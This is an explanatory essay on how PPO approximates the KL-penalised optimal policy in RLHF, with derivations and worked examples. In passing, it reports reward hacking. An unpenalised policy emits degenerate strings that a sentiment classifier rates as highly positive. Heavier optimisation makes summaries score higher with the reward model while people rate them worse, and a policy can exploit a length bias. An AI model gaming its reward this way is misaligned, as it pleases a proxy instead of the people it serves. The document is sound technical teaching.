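# How PPO approximates the optimal policy in RLHF, and what the approximation costs

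## The RLHF pipeline and its objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which one they would choose, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. The method suits goals that are hard to write down but easy to recognise, such as a good summary or a helpful tone. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as part of what is today called post-training, the methods developers apply once a model has learned to predict text from the web.

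In the standard recipe, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The original recipe carried out this last stage with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a model in limited steps from samples of its own output.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. To answer a prompt x, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

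π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns to each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, an action can be a single token, with the prompt and the tokens so far as the situation, or the entire response, with the prompt alone as the situation. The second view makes the task a "bandit" problem, in which each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. RLHF's objective is defined over whole responses, but the model chooses one token at a time, and much of PPO's machinery exists to translate that objective into updates to the token choices.

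### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text, and a continuation is often a poor answer. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training. Prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it gives the right name and then continues with text about state governors, legislative deadlines and the calendar.

Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by imitation. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to raise the probability of each token in the written answers. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy π, and a frozen copy of it usually becomes the reference model, π_ref, which the policy should stay close to.

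The case for learning from comparisons rests partly on the limits of imitation. Good answers are expensive to write, and the imitation objective treats all departures from them alike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) adds that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

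### The reward model

The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarisation work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and read the score only at the token that ends the response. The layer also outputs numbers at earlier tokens, but these are almost always negative and are not used in training.

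Nobody labels responses with the "true" score, so the scores have to come out of the comparisons. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

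Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and four points to 98%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one.

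Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data. Keeping the pairs from each prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting.

Comparisons determine the scores only up to an additive constant, so adding five points to every response's score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero. The shift is harmless because it changes every policy's average reward by the same amount. The scale of the scores does matter, because it determines how much a point of reward counts against the penalty introduced in the next stage.

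Labellers in the same project agreed 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy. This is respectable given how much people disagree, but it means r is an estimate of a noisy quantity, based on responses that particular models happened to produce.

### KL divergence

The last ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For one prompt, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model is

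KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

with the sum running over all responses y. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

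KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and exchanging them here gives 0.51 nats. If the policy never produces B, KL(π‖π_ref) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. RLHF uses KL(π‖π_ref), so the penalty is moderate when a policy abandons responses that the reference model would have given, but large when it favours responses that the reference model almost never gives. For example, the penalty is 13.8 nats if the policy always produces a response to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million.

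### The objective

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts from a dataset and responses from the policy, and the KL divergence is likewise an average over prompts. The KL coefficient β is a price: it states how many points of reward one nat of divergence costs. The two-response example shows the trade. Let the reward model give A one point and B none.

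| Policy (A / B) | Expected reward | KL, nats | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 (the reference model) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Always answering A is worse than answering A nine times in ten at the higher value of β, but better at the lower one. Reward and β affect the best policy only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This makes values of β from different projects hard to compare. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled their rewards to a variance of one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, whereas Ouyang and colleagues reported only a shift of the mean.

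In practice the penalty enters as a deduction from each response's score. The training algorithm receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and the average of the log ratio over the policy's own samples is exactly the KL divergence. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the log ratio is a sum over tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues charged it token by token. This stage needs prompts but no further human labels; theirs used about 31,000. Their final models also had a third term in the objective, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well and so limited the loss of other abilities. The basic objective has just the two terms.

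### Why there is a penalty

Much of the reason to constrain the policy is that the reward model is an imperfect record of what people want. It is reliable only on text similar to what people compared. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, including text unlike anything in the comparison data, where a high score may be meaningless.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy with no penalty to continue passages from novels. The reward came from a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews to rate how positive a text was. For every passage they printed, the policy returned the same string, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% likely to be positive.

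Stiennon and colleagues ran the more informative test, because they varied the penalty strength β and had people judge the results. They trained summarisation policies against one reward model, and labellers compared the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so higher reward-model scores went with worse summaries.

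The penalty also preserves variety. Left to maximise reward alone, a policy has no reason to give any response but the top-scoring one. Expanding the logarithm splits the penalty in two:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β × (entropy of π) + β × E[log π_ref(y | x)]

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so the first part rewards the policy for spreading probability across several responses. The second part penalizes it for text that is improbable under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues tested a policy with an entropy bonus but no reference model, and it produced more varied gibberish with the same near-perfect score. The second part is therefore what keeps the text sensible.

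A coding error in the same project flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have led to incoherent text, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the reversed reward led the policy to write fluent text of that kind whatever the prompt.

This kind of penalty will not catch errors the reward model makes on ordinary text. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the improvement made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time. A policy can exploit a bias toward length without moving far from the reference model. Maximizing the objective is therefore different from pleasing people, and how well an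 algorithm maximizes it has to be judged by the objective itself.

### Where the recipe came from

In 2017, Paul Christiano and co-authors trained agents on human comparisons in Atari games and simulated robotics. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and added the KL penalty, which earlier work on dialogue and music had used. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a story, but the summarisation models mostly copied sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues improved the labelling and used larger models. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the procedure to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's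 customers submitted, producing InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

All three projects were OpenAI's and used PPO for the final stage. The objective is defined independently of PPO, and for a given reward model, reference model and β, a short formula describes its single best policy. Yet Ziegler and colleagues reported that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. Unless the reward models also differed, at least some of those runs must have stopped away from the optimum. How close does PPO come to the best policy, and how much instability, tuning and computation does that involve?

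## Theory: the optimal policy and why it cannot be computed

To say how far PPO stops from the best policy, one has to know what the best policy is. For any reward model, reference model and β, it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

with the sum running over all possible responses y. The optimal policy π* starts from the reference model's probability for a response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the partition function, makes the results add up to one. Every prompt has its own Z.

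### The proof

A proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) takes the form of a single identity, which also measures how far any other policy falls short. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward and the penalty fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

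By the definition of π*, the denominator equals Z(x) π*(y | x). Taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and its KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only policy that maximises J, and the maximum is β log Z(x). This requires Z(x) to be finite, which it is whenever rewards have an upper limit. Averaging over prompts gives the full objective.

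By this identity, a policy's distance from π* is its shortfall from the maximum objective divided by β. A policy 0.3 points below the maximum at β = 0.1 is therefore 3 nats from π*. Training logs can be used to compare two runs with the same reward model, reference model and β. Both runs have the same β log Z, so the one with the higher objective is closer to π*, and the gap between their objectives divided by β is the difference in their distances. Calculating either run's own distance from π* requires the value of Z.

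### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(r/β), β = 1 | π*, β = 1 | π_ref × exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | π*, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | 0.600 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 2.217 | 0.268 |
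| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 5.460 | 0.660 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.154 | 1 | Z = 8.277 | 1 |

At β = 1 the most probable response is B, even though C has the higher reward. The reference model gives B three times the probability of C, and C's extra point of reward multiplies its weight by only 2.72. Halving β squares that factor and makes C more probable than B. At β = 0.1, C gets 99.99% of the probability. As β grows, π* moves back towards the reference model.

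The highest attainable objective at β = 1 is log 2.154, or 0.768. The reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no KL penalty, so its objective is 0.268 below the maximum, and this gap equals KL(π_ref‖π*) in nats. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of log 10, or 2.303 nats, for an objective of −0.303, so a policy that maximizes reward alone can do worse than the reference model with no further training.

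For the two-response example in the previous section, the formula gives A a probability of 0.88 at β = 0.5. The policy that answered A nine times in ten was therefore almost optimal.

Z disappears when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

π*(C | x) / π*(B | x) = [π_ref(C | x) / π_ref(B | x)] × exp((r(x, C) − r(x, B))/β)

π* depends only on the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Preference comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant, but this constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing π*. Since the probability of a response under π* is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under π*. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but a response can start with a probability so small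 that no realistic reward makes it common.

### Where the formula came from

The formula is older than RLHF. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) studied control problems with a KL penalty for changing what a system would do if left alone, and showed that the best controls follow analytically from the value function. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) expressed the whole problem as minimising a single KL divergence. The solution is the uncontrolled system's distribution over trajectories, multiplied by the exponential of minus the cost and divided by Z, and the lowest attainable cost is −log Z. This is the RLHF solution at β = 1 if the trajectory is a response, the uncontrolled system is the reference model and the cost is the negative reward.

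Control theorists also saw that such a problem is a probabilistic inference problem. Levine (2018) reviewed this work in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* and explained that the equivalence is exact when actions have deterministic effects. Text generation meets this condition because appending a token to a text has only one possible result.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applied the idea to RLHF. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the three-response example, the prior probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The evidence is 2.72 times as likely under B as under A, and 7.39 times as likely under C as under A. Bayes' rule then gives posterior probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343.

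This view is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. A developer can choose a bad target, for instance because the reward model misjudges what people want, or can fail to approximate a good one. PPO's shortfall is a failure of approximation. Part of it may be unavoidable because, as Korbak and colleagues note, a given network may be unable to represent π*. In that case, the best training can do is find the weights that minimize the average KL(π‖π*).

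They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the task. They observe that maximising reward without a KL term makes a model collapse onto a few outputs, while some methods that minimise a divergence from a target work well without reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable argument for thinking in terms of targets, but it is not evidence against PPO, because by the identity, maximising the penalised reward and minimising KL(π‖π*) are the same problem. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on training settings.

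In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave a full proof for the RLHF objective. They also trained a policy directly on comparisons, which is possible because Z cancels when two responses are compared.

### A limit and a price

One can also maximise expected reward subject to a limit on divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. This problem has the same solutions as the objective with a KL penalty. Suppose that π* for some β has a divergence of exactly K. Any policy's expected reward equals its objective J plus β times its divergence. A policy within the limit has no higher J than π* and no more divergence, so its expected reward is no higher, and π* also solves the constrained problem.

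β is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, which is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the limit loosens. In the example, β = 1 corresponds to a limit of 0.297 nats and an expected reward of 1.064, while β = 0.5 corresponds to 1.061 nats and 1.587. Between these limits, the reward rises by an average of 0.68 points per nat, which lies between the two values of β, as expected. A limit above 2.303 nats has no effect, because even the policy that always answers C satisfies it.

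Doubling every reward changes the optimal policy when β is fixed, but not when the divergence limit is fixed, because the multiplier then doubles too. A single β sets only the average divergence over prompts, and it lets the policy diverge more on prompts where the responses differ widely in reward. An equal limit for every prompt would require a separate β for each.

### The sum over responses

Computing the product π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) for one response takes one pass through the reference model and one through the reward model, but computing Z(x) requires that product for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵⁰, or about 10²³⁵, responses of 50 tokens (roughly two sentences). A machine scoring 10¹⁸ responses per second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

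So nobody finds the exact maximiser by enumeration, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents PPO as one approximate optimiser of the objective. The sum is too large to calculate exactly, but Z is an average, so it can be estimated from a sample, just as pollsters estimate averages over millions of people from a thousand interviews.

### Writing a response one token at a time

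A language model has to choose its first token before the rest of the response exists. To draw from π*, it would need to know at each point how much reward the possible continuations hold. The quantity that carries this information is the soft value of a prefix:

V(x, y₁, …, y_t) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the prefix. The optimal policy's token probabilities are then

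π*(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) = π_ref(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) × exp([V(x, y₁, …, y_t) − V(x, y₁, …, y_t−1)]/β)

Each token gains or loses probability according to how much it changes the soft value. The soft value is β log Z(x) before the first token and equals the reward once the response is finished.

Suppose A begins with "No" in the three-response example, while B and C begin with "Yes". The reference model starts with "Yes" 40% of the time and then continues to B three times out of four. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) after "Yes" is 0.75 × 2.718 + 0.25 × 7.389 = 3.886, so the soft value is log 3.886 = 1.36. This lies between the ordinary average reward after "Yes", 1.25, and the best possible reward, 2, and it moves towards the best as β falls. After "No", the average of exp(r) is 1, so the average over all responses is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.886 = 2.154. π* therefore starts with "Yes" with probability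 0.4 × 3.886/2.154 = 0.72, which matches the combined probability of B and C in the table.

The sum is trivial with two continuations, but in real text each prefix needs its own sum over too many continuations to enumerate. Scoring the prefix with the reward model doesn't avoid this sum, because the reward model is trained only on its score at the end of a response.

Kappen and colleagues could calculate backwards from the last step because many trajectories in their control problems pass through the same state, so the calculation from that state onward only has to be done once. In RLHF, the reward model scores the whole response, so every distinct prefix is a separate state, and there are already 10⁴⁷ possible prefixes of ten tokens. Even in control problems, the memory needed for the exact calculation grows quickly. A puzzle with four blocks, six positions and 11 time steps needed about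 15 gigabytes, and Kappen and colleagues used approximations for larger cases.

Researchers have trained networks to approximate the soft values that cannot be computed exactly. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2024) learns functions that approximate the exponentiated soft value and uses them to steer generation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) applies a similar method to agents, which take many actions in an environment. It runs several attempts in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others. With exact soft values, the surviving attempts would approach draws from π* as their number grew. To simplify the problem, the network learns the ordinary expected reward instead, which introduces some bias.

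### Estimating Z from samples

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so a program can estimate it by drawing n responses, scoring them and averaging their values of exp(r/β). It is hard to estimate accurately this way because the values differ so much. At β = 0.1, a response that scores two points more than another contributes 485 million times as much to the sum, so a few rare responses may account for nearly all of it.

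Statisticians call this kind of estimate importance sampling: it uses samples from one distribution to learn about another, and weights each by the ratio of the two probabilities. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is about

n ≈ exp(KL(target‖sampler))

and that this number is both necessary and sufficient. They derived the corresponding result for partition functions too. Here the target is π* and the sampler is the reference model, so the relevant distance is KL(π*‖π_ref). If it is 10 nats, the estimate takes about 22,000 samples. If it is 20 nats, it takes about 500 million. Each sample is a complete response with a reward-model score, and the count starts afresh for every prompt. For the 31,000 or so prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, 10 nats per prompt would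 mean about 680 million responses.

A response typical of π* is about exp(KL) times as probable under π* as under the reference model, so the reference model produces responses of that kind only about once in exp(KL) draws. A smaller sample usually contains none, and the estimate of Z is then too low.

The threshold is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the log of the probability ratio typically varies by s nats between responses, the required number can be higher or lower by a factor of around exp(s). *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the closely related problem of estimating the probability of a rare event. Translated to Z, this condition requires n to be large compared with the ratio π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for nearly all the responses that π* would produce.

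An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows how misleading an error estimate based on samples can be. Each sample is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the distribution of that number for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 samples, but the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the true requirement may be dozens of times larger. They drew up to a million samples, and the error estimated from those samples stayed fairly small throughout, falsely suggesting that the calculation had converged. They also proved that, for any chosen tolerance, the estimated error will very probably fall below it by some sample size that does not depend on how far apart the two distributions are.

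Calculating the variance exactly avoids the false signal but overestimates the number of samples needed, giving about 2.8 million for the two coins. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the overestimate to squaring the weights, which lets rare, very large ones dominate, whereas KL divergence averages their logarithms.

If no reward exceeds r_max, a program can sample from π* exactly without knowing Z or any soft value. It draws a response from the reference model, keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and otherwise tries again. In the three-response example, this takes 3.4 attempts on average at β = 1. In general, the average number of attempts is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which is at least exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)). This method therefore also requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the KL divergence, and it requires them again for every answer.

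### When the estimate is feasible

The number of samples needed depends on how far π* lies from the reference model, and β limits that distance. Since π* scores at least as high on the objective as the reference model, KL(π*‖π_ref) cannot exceed the gain in expected reward divided by β. A gain of two points allows up to 20 nats at β = 0.1 but only 2 nats at β = 1, where a modest sample is enough.

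Pass-or-fail rewards are the most favourable common case. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as in much training on mathematics, and the reference model succeeds with probability p, then

Z(x) = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

The enormous sum now depends on only one unknown, the proportion p of the reference model's responses that succeed. The KL divergence of π* from the reference model is at most log(1/p), so the required sample size is at most on the order of 1/p, about the number of attempts needed to see one success.

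Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimated β log Z(x) for each training problem in this way, using eight reference samples and β = 0.5. For a problem that the reference model solves 30% of the time, the true value is 0.54. Two successes out of eight give an estimate of 0.48, and three give 0.61. Taking the logarithm biases the estimate, but the paper shows that this bias shrinks quickly with more samples as long as p is not too close to zero.

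A small β makes rare successes far more important. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. At β = 0.5, the true value of β log Z is 0.003, so an estimate of zero from eight failures is nearly correct. At β = 0.05, the true value is 0.65, but eight samples will still all be failures 99% of the time, giving the same estimate of zero.

Brantley and colleagues lowered β from the value they used for the estimate to 0.001 for training, so that the policy could optimize reward more freely. At that setting, β log Z for the problem with a 30% success rate is 0.999 rather than 0.54. Their estimate took little compute and was fairly accurate, but it described the optimum of an objective with a much stronger KL penalty than the one they trained with.

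## Theory: how PPO works towards the optimal policy from samples

PPO needs no estimate of Z. To improve a policy, an algorithm only has to know which small changes to the network's weights would raise the objective, and Z has no bearing on that. For one prompt, the identity from the previous section is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The weights affect π but not Z, so the gradient with respect to the weights is

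∇J(π) = −β ∇KL(π‖π*)

A small step up the objective is also a step towards π*, even though nobody can calculate π* or the distance to it.

### A gradient from the policy's own samples

The objective for one prompt is the average penalised reward of the policy's responses, Σ π(y | x) R(x, y), where R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Changing the weights affects this sum in two ways, because π appears both in front of R and inside it. The effect inside R adds up to −β Σ π ∇log π, which is the same as −β Σ ∇π. Probabilities always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero and this part vanishes. The other part is Σ ∇π(y | x) R(x, y). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, a substitution that Lambert calls the log-derivative trick, it is also an average over the policy's own responses:

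∇J(π) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

We can compute everything inside the brackets for any single response using the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Averaging over a batch of sampled responses gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient.

The same cancellation means that subtracting any number b, called a baseline, from R leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as b does not depend on the sampled response. If b is the policy's average penalised reward for the prompt, R − b is the advantage of the response. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored above this average and lowers the probability of the rest.

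In the three-response example, training starts at π = π_ref, so there is no penalty yet. The average reward is 0.5, and the advantages of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the policy consists of three logits, one per response, which are the numbers that a network converts into probabilities. The gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, which is −0.30 for A and 0.15 for both B and C. C's advantage is three times B's, but their gradients are equal because the policy produces C a third as often.

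Substituting the formula for π* into R shows where these pushes lead:

R(x, y) = β log Z(x) + β log [π*(y | x)/π(y | x)]

A response's penalised reward is above β log Z when the policy gives it less probability than the optimal policy does, and below when it gives it more. As C becomes more common, its penalty grows and its penalised reward falls from 2, while A's rises from 0 as A becomes rarer. At the optimum, all three responses have a penalised reward of β log Z, or 0.768, so every advantage is zero. For C, this value is 2 − log(0.343/0.1), and for A it is 0 − log(0.279/0.6).

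### One round of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. Simpler policy gradient methods take one gradient step on each batch of samples and then discard the batch. PPO takes several steps on each batch, and much of its design is meant to make that safe.

A round of RLHF begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy, called π_old for the rest of the round, generates a response to each prompt, and the program stores the probability π_old assigned to each token in the response. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 responses for their style tasks and 512 for summarisation. Each run used two million responses, which makes about 2,000 rounds for a style task and 3,900 for summarisation.

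The reward model then scores each finished response. PPO expects a reward at every step, so the program has to distribute the penalised reward over the tokens. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, describe the usual arrangement in open-source code. Token t gets

R_t = −β log [π_old(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) / π_ref(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)]

and the last token gets r(x, y) as well. The sum over tokens is R(x, y), so this changes nothing in the objective.

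Next, the value network, or critic, predicts the total of the R_t still to come for each prefix, so its predictions include the KL penalties. It is usually a language model with an output layer that gives one number per token. Training minimises the squared difference between prediction and outcome. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes initialising the critic as a copy of the reward model.

The critic's predictions allow a separate advantage for each token. Write v_t for the prediction just before token t, with v_T+1 = 0 after the last one. The surprise at token t is

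δ_t = R_t + v_t+1 − v_t

which is the reward received plus the change in what the critic expects. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the surprises from token t onwards with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_t+1 + λ² δ_t+2 + …

(The general formula replaces λ with γλ and multiplies v_t+1 by γ, where γ discounts later rewards. RLHF normally sets γ = 1.)

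In the version of the example where B and C both begin with "Yes", an accurate critic at the start of training predicts 0.5 before the first token and 1.25 after "Yes". If the policy writes B, which scores 1, the surprises are 0.75 for "Yes" and −0.25 for the continuation. The continuation gets a negative advantage even though B is better than the average response, because responses that begin with "Yes" average 1.25.

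λ determines how PPO calculates the advantage of "Yes". At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual outcome minus the first prediction, which is 0.5 if B follows and 1.5 if C follows. At λ = 0, it is 0.75 in both cases, which is the correct average without the noise. But λ = 0 relies entirely on the critic. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.25 after "Yes", the advantage would be −0.25, and training would discourage the better opening. At λ = 1, that error would not affect the advantage of "Yes". Intermediate values are less noisy than λ = 1 and less sensitive to this error than λ = 0.

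Finally, the program updates the policy. Let ρ_t be the probability that the policy now gives to token t, divided by the probability π_old gave it. PPO maximises the average over all sampled tokens of

min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t)

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Ziegler and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch. At the first, every ratio is exactly 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. At later steps, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio passes 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps its full gradient, so the optimiser can still bring it back.

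Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range, but the ratio can still go well beyond it because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

Schulman and colleagues tested several versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, mainly because the score on one task was far below the random policy's. This is good evidence that reusing samples needs some restraint, though the networks were small (two layers of 64 units) and the tasks did not involve language.

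If we treat each response in the example as a single action, clipping at 0.2 lets C's probability grow by about 20% a round. Going from 0.1 to 0.343 is a 3.43-fold increase, which takes about seven rounds, since 1.2⁶ is 2.99 and 1.2⁷ is 3.58. In real text the limit applies to each token, so it is much looser for whole responses. If all 50 tokens of a response became 20% more probable, the response would become 9,100 times as probable without any token leaving the clipping range.

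### Two restraints with different jobs

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which stays the same throughout training. The penalty is part of the objective, so β helps determine which policy is optimal. Clipping compares the policy with π_old, which changes every round, and limits how far the policy moves on one batch. At π* the true advantages are all zero, so clipping has no effect there. The clipping range ε therefore affects the speed and path of training, but not the policy that training would ideally reach.

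Clipping is needed even with the KL penalty, because the program calculates the penalty only once per round, using π_old, and then treats it as a fixed part of the advantages. In the first round of the example, the penalty is zero for every response. Without clipping, an optimiser maximising the average of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 would put all the probability on C. The previous section showed that this policy is worse than the reference model, but the penalty would not reflect this until the next round.

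An idealised round makes the division of labour precise. Suppose the round maximises the average advantage minus α KL(π‖π_old), where α is the price of leaving the previous policy. Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, gives the solution to updates of this kind: multiply each old probability by exp(advantage/α) and rescale so that the results sum to one. Inserting the expression for R above gives

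π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x)^(1 − β/α) × π*(y | x)^(β/α)

With α = 5β, each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap in the log odds between any two responses, leaving 11% of the gap after ten rounds. A larger α slows convergence but doesn't change the policy reached in the limit. If α is less than β/2, each round overshoots by more than the previous gap, and the policy never converges.

Clipping is a cruder substitute for the α penalty. Schulman and colleagues also tried penalizing the divergence between π_old and the new policy, and the best setting had an average score of 0.74 on their robotics tasks. They also called this penalty's coefficient β, which is easy to confuse with the β of RLHF.

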